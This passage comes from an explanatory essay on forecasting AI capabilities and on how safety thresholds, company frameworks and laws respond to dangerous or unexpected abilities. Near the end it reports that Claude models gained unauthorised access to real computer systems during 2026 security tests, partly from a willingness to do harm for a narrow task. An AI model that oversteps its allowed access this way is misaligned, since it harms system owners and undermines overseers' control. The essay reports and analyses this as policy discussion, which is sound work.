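Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to the models of one period, then checked it against those of the next three months. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is weak evidence of a good fit, because a curve that is much too high has every model below it and still misses the target by only 2 points. Zhang and colleagues also used a second measure, which penalises curves for being too far from the scores, and it stayed stable on the same four tests. Across all six tests, the average error in coverage was 2.2 points, compared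 with 3.6 for a method that ignored computing power. The checks used only amounts of computing power already present in the earlier data, so the results are weak evidence about models larger than any yet built.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters kept rising over about four years, from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. Developers had found better ways to train models of the same size. A forecaster who looked only at size or computing power would have missed almost all of the improvement.

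The forecasting network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses the first 20% of one model's training run to predict its scores over the remaining 80%. The average error is small but varies widely between tests. It is about half a point on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and more than five points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The network also gives a range that should contain 80% of the true scores, and it contained 77.6%. This is good calibration, but the evaluation included no model larger than 12 billion parameters.

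Predicting when a new ability will appear is harder. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) did so for one simple ability, continuing a sequence from the prompt, which appears abruptly. Part of the network must first learn to attend to the previous token, and Howe used that change as an early warning.

Howe trained 30 very small networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ability appeared about 975 training steps, or roughly 15% of the run, after the alarm. A method based on the training loss also ranked the networks correctly, but it gave only about 50 steps of notice. Howe used half of the networks to set a range for the forecast, and the range held for all 15 of the others. With the rule fixed beforehand, the forecast also held for all 10 new networks that were wider and for 9 of 10 new networks trained on a different artificial language.

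The fixed number of steps failed when Howe changed how fast the networks learned, since halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap. A proportional rule worked better:

time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the ability should appear at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. This rule was right for all five networks in a further test. But a precursor can appear for other reasons. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, then trained ten networks that could not acquire the copying ability, and the alarm went off in all ten. Combining the alarm with early signs of the ability in the network's behaviour eliminated the false alarms.

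The result shows that an abrupt ability can be predicted, at least in small networks. Howe says the method is not established for the most advanced models, and it would be hard to apply to them because researchers don't know the precursors of most abilities that worry them, and a company that trains one enormous model can't compare 30 copies. The warning would also be short, since 15% of a three-month training run is about two weeks. That would help a developer decide whether to continue training but would do little for a hospital that needs a year to replace its software.

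To get earlier warning, forecasters extend trends across many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of general ability, which tracks progress even after individual tests become too easy. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

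Three years of progress at that rate comes to 1.65 units. That much progress would take two and a half years at the fast end of the range and about three years and eight months at the slow end. The 14-month difference is longer than defenders in the example need to build everything. The spread is even wider when expressed in time horizons. Ho and colleagues project that by October 2028 AI will complete tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These ranges assume that the trend continues, but trends can change. For example, the AI Security Institute's curve for cyber tasks would have put one milestone about a year too late.

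### From a test score to a harm

These methods predict different things, and most of them stop well short of what defenders want to know.

| What people want to predict | How far these methods go |
|---|---|
| A score | Zhang and colleagues and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* predict scores on existing tests, mostly for open models of familiar sizes |
| A date | Howe predicts when one simple ability will appear within a training run; Ho and colleagues project general ability over years, with a wide range |
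| The crossing of a danger threshold | Possible only if somebody can express the threshold as a score |
| A harm | None of them attempts this |

Even when a threshold is a score, a small forecasting error can matter a great deal. If a developer must add safeguards at 50% and the forecast is 49%, give or take two points, the developer doesn't know whether the model will reach the threshold. Thresholds for biological weapons are harder to forecast because Anthropic and OpenAI define them by how much a model would help certain people rather than by a score, and someone has to judge whether test results amount to that much help. On a related question, skilled forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help the novices in Hong's trial.

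Forecasting harm also requires predictions about people. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, who wrote an essay in 2021 predicting what AI would be like by 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. This is one person's record, but other forecasts have gone wrong in similar ways. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised by September 2025. Meanwhile, most observers had failed to anticipate "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot that flatters and agrees with its user appears to worsen the user's delusions. People had expected for years that chatbots would become fluent and agreeable, but psychiatrists could not have predicted these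 cases from even a perfect forecast of chatbots' test scores.

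## What should safety tests, thresholds and laws respond to?

Safety rules should require costly safeguards when a model is dangerous, and can use model size to decide which models developers must test. A surprising result is a good reason to test a model further but a poor reason to restrict it. The main company frameworks and laws already work roughly this way. Their main weaknesses are that they let companies judge their own models and lack reliable figures for harm.

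### Danger, surprise and scale

Every rule needs a trigger, the condition that makes a duty apply. Regulators could choose a dangerous ability, a result that nobody forecast, or the amount of computing power used in training.

| Trigger | What the rule would cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A model that can break into company networks, whether or not anyone expected it | A dangerous ability that nobody tests for |
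| Surprise | GPT-3's three-digit addition, and an unexpected ability to help make weapons | Hacking ability that improves exactly on trend |
| Scale | Every very large model, including harmless ones | A small model that somebody has trained unusually well or specialised for weapons work |

Basing duties on surprise would also create odd incentives. If two companies built equally dangerous hacking models and only one had forecast the result, the other would carry all the duties. A company could escape them by predicting that its next model would be able to do everything. Some surprises happen by chance. A developer that makes 200 forecasts, each with a 95% range, should expect about ten results to fall outside their ranges even if its method is perfect. Still, an unexpected score suggests that the developer understands the model less well than it thought, so it is worth spending a few days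 checking related abilities.

Scale is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows before training begins how much computing power it plans to use. But the abilities of models of a given size change quickly, as the steep rise in small models' mathematics scores showed. A fixed limit is therefore a bad way to choose which models to restrict, though it is reasonable for choosing which ones to test.

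### Current frameworks and laws

Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' thresholds in July 2026. The table lists those thresholds alongside the two best-known legal regimes, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53.

| Framework or law | What starts a duty | Role of surprise | Where forecasts enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, to commit serious sabotage, or to automate research | None in the thresholds | Expected progress can be enough to meet the research threshold |
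| OpenAI, April 2025 | Set levels of ability in biology, cyber offence and AI self-improvement | None in the thresholds | OpenAI prepares safeguards for levels it expects models to reach |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | None in the thresholds | Early-warning tests, meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches the level |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, then tiers of risk | Developers must test for unexpected and emergent properties | Estimates of when models will pass the next tier, plus a safety margin |
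| SB 53, 2025 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties need annual revenue above $500 million | The law covers "foreseeable" catastrophic risks | Each developer decides in its own framework |

Two of Anthropic's thresholds distinguish "novel" weapons from known ones, but "novel" describes the weapon. A model that reaches either threshold counts the same whether its developers predicted this or were surprised. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

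All three companies compare at least some abilities with a fixed point in the past, which matters when progress is steady. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses roughly the AI of 2023. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the last one. After eight generations the chance has more than doubled, but a rule that required safeguards only when the chance doubled from one model to the next would never apply.

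The EU Code is the only one of the five to give emergence an explicit role in testing. Developers who sign it agree to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, as well as tests for known threats such as cyber offence and biological weapons. Testing seems the right place to consider unexpected behaviour, since testers can look for it without assuming it will be harmful.

Read strictly, the word "foreseeable" in SB 53 could exclude a danger that nobody could have anticipated. The exclusion is probably narrow, because courts usually ask whether people could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and AI-assisted hacking is already widely known. A bigger limitation, which Anterola and colleagues point out, is that California penalises developers only for breaking their own frameworks. A company with a lax framework therefore has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking. Zhang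 (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes government involvement in weapons and cyber risks as mostly enforcing transparency.

### Margins and early triggers

Forecasts matter most in deciding how often to test and how large a safety margin to leave. Anthropic used to aim for a sixfold margin in scale between its current models and a dangerous threshold, but it dropped the figure in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) explains in its published history of the policy that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods. It considered the risk minimal at a time when abilities were improving "more smoothly with scale".

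This is a sound argument about margins. If abilities improve smoothly, a developer can safely test less often and leave a smaller gap. But smooth improvement is no reason to think that the ability beyond the gap is any less harmful. Anthropic also no longer takes smoothness for granted. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models.

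Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, though Anthropic itself decides what counts as "significantly". The separate analysis is important because an ability that doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking tasks, grows about 2.4-fold in six months.

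Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, if progress normally amounts to a 9-fold increase in effective scale each year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner explains that expectations are useful here because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished.

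The public can't easily check this kind of trigger. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, and it kept some of its forecasts private. Crossing the threshold also doesn't mean a catastrophe is likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it, but agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

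What a company does after a model crosses a threshold matters more than when the model crosses it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The current policy commits it to measures such as logging all critical AI development and testing models for hidden misbehaviour. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet its more demanding recommendations alone, because a company that stopped might leave AI development to less careful rivals. An early trigger therefore gains time only for the measures a company is willing to take while its competitors continue development.

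### A threshold based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that would apply to every company. They estimate how much extra harm a model would cause each year, then ask how far a company would have to restrict access to keep the harm acceptable. Their cyber example uses a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | $500 billion (90% range $100 billion to $1 trillion) | Surveys of victims and spending on security |
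| The model's ability | 6 complete attacks in 10 attempts on AISI's 32-step range | Test results |
| Extra attacks and extra successes | Separate values for each type of attacker | The researchers' assumptions |
| **Result:** extra harm if anyone can use the model online | $67.9 billion a year | Calculation |
| **Result:** access that would keep extra harm below $1 billion | About 1.5% of the public level | Calculation |

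About $50 billion of the extra harm comes from common crimes such as fraudulent emails, and about $18 billion from more skilled attackers. The total excludes any help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the harm from common crimes, $30.7 billion would remain. With the lowest estimate of cybercrime, the original total would fall to about $14 billion, still well above $1 billion.

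The comparison with $1 billion is the weakest part. California's law applies that figure to the damage from a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they add up a year of mostly small crimes. Anything that increased global cybercrime by 0.2% would add $1 billion in damage a year, and email has surely added far more. A yearly total needs a higher limit, or some way of counting the benefits. The method is more useful for showing which facts regulators lack, above all how well identity checks and misuse filters keep criminals out.

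Their lowest proposed threshold doesn't depend on any of the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole 32-step attack using at most 100 million tokens. Two models from April 2026 have done this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply, but it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. A company can be careful without a threshold, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to.

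Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts and an 8% chance of failing all fifty. The test would also miss a model that lacks only one step, which a skilled criminal could supply. Anterola and colleagues suggest further thresholds for finding flaws and for attacking well-defended targets. These would matter more now that the best models have passed the first threshold.

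### Matching the response to the case

The most useful response to a danger that people can see coming is to set a deadline for building a defence. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to become as effective at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October. The company judged for itself whether it had met the goal, but anyone could have seen if it was late. A government could give makers of hospital software a deadline for automatic security updates, based on when people will probably be able to download a model that exploits old flaws.

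Unforeseen dangers call for broad testing before release and for monitoring afterwards, which can reveal what the tests missed. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." During security tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, in three cases because someone had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. No capability threshold would have revealed the misconfiguration. The incidents led Anthropic to change its practices and were one reason it raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", as SC Media's *Anthropic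 details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports.

Monitoring works best when the developer can still change or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do neither, so testing before release has to be more thorough.

Developers need no special duties for a capability that is unexpected but harmless. If a model unexpectedly becomes very good at crosswords, its developer might spend an afternoon checking whether the same skill helps it guess passwords, and if it doesn't, there is nothing to restrict.

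### When experts disagree about the danger

AI help with biology is a harder case for this scheme, because companies foresaw the ability but experts dispute how dangerous it is. A rule based on surprise wouldn't cover it, and one based on scale would require testing but not any particular response to the results. Anterola and colleagues tried their expected-harm method and found too little evidence to set a threshold.

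The risk of a biological attack is hard to estimate partly because an attacker has to complete several stages, and AI may help greatly with planning while hardly helping with physical materials. Some stages can also be completed in more than one way. If an attacker has three independent ways to obtain a pathogen, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 3%, so an analyst who considers only one will underestimate the risk.

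Experts can still agree on a response without agreeing on the danger. Suppose one expert sees a 1% chance that AI adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, and another sees a 50% chance. Filters costing $20 million a year would prevent half of those deaths, and a $3 billion ban on AI in biology would prevent all of them.

| | Cautious expert (50%) | Sceptical expert (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths that filters prevent | 250 | 5 |
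| Cost of filters per death prevented | $80,000 | $4 million |
| Expected deaths that a ban prevents | 500 | 10 |
| Cost of a ban per death prevented | $6 million | $300 million |

If both experts would spend up to $10 million to prevent a death, both should support the filters, but only the cautious one should support the ban. The numbers are invented, and a real calculation would have to include the useful research that filters block. But the example shows why companies can reasonably add moderate safeguards while the dispute continues. More expensive measures need better evidence, so governments should also fund new trials and set a date for reviewing the safeguards.

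### Amodei's proposal and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls for laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggests that governments should be able to block training or releases. Parekh's *AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

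The wait would apply to a new frontier model even if no test had found it dangerous. The best argument for it is that if AI makes AI research much faster, defenders will have less and less time to prepare for each new generation. But a 60-day wait would probably delay the next model by less than 60 days, since researchers could keep working with older models. It also wouldn't keep the new model away from attackers, because their access depends on when and how the company releases it.

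Some critics argue that such laws are premature. Tayyar Madabushi argued this about existential threats in 2024, preferring to concentrate on harms such as fraud. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The objection is reasonable where there is little evidence, as with biological attacks, because a badly chosen rule could hinder research for years without preventing any harm. It is weaker against assessments and incident reports, which would supply some of the missing evidence. It also doesn't apply to rules about cyberattacks, which can do severe damage without threatening humanity's survival.

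Sacks also calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He could be right even if the danger is real. A $10 million audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $20 million. The wait, however, would probably slow the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to build with. Exempting small companies from audits would reduce the unfairness, though one of them might build a dangerous model. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) favours regulation but also warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

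*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people harmed by a defective product sue its maker. Liability has an advantage for unforeseen dangers because a regulator doesn't have to identify them in advance. Where liability is strict, victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. But liability works less well for catastrophes, because a developer can lose only what it has. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A developer with $50 billion in assets has an expected loss of only $500 million, a twentieth of the harm. Liability therefore gives companies good reason to prevent fraud and ordinary break-ins, but too little reason to prevent the rare attack that would bankrupt them.
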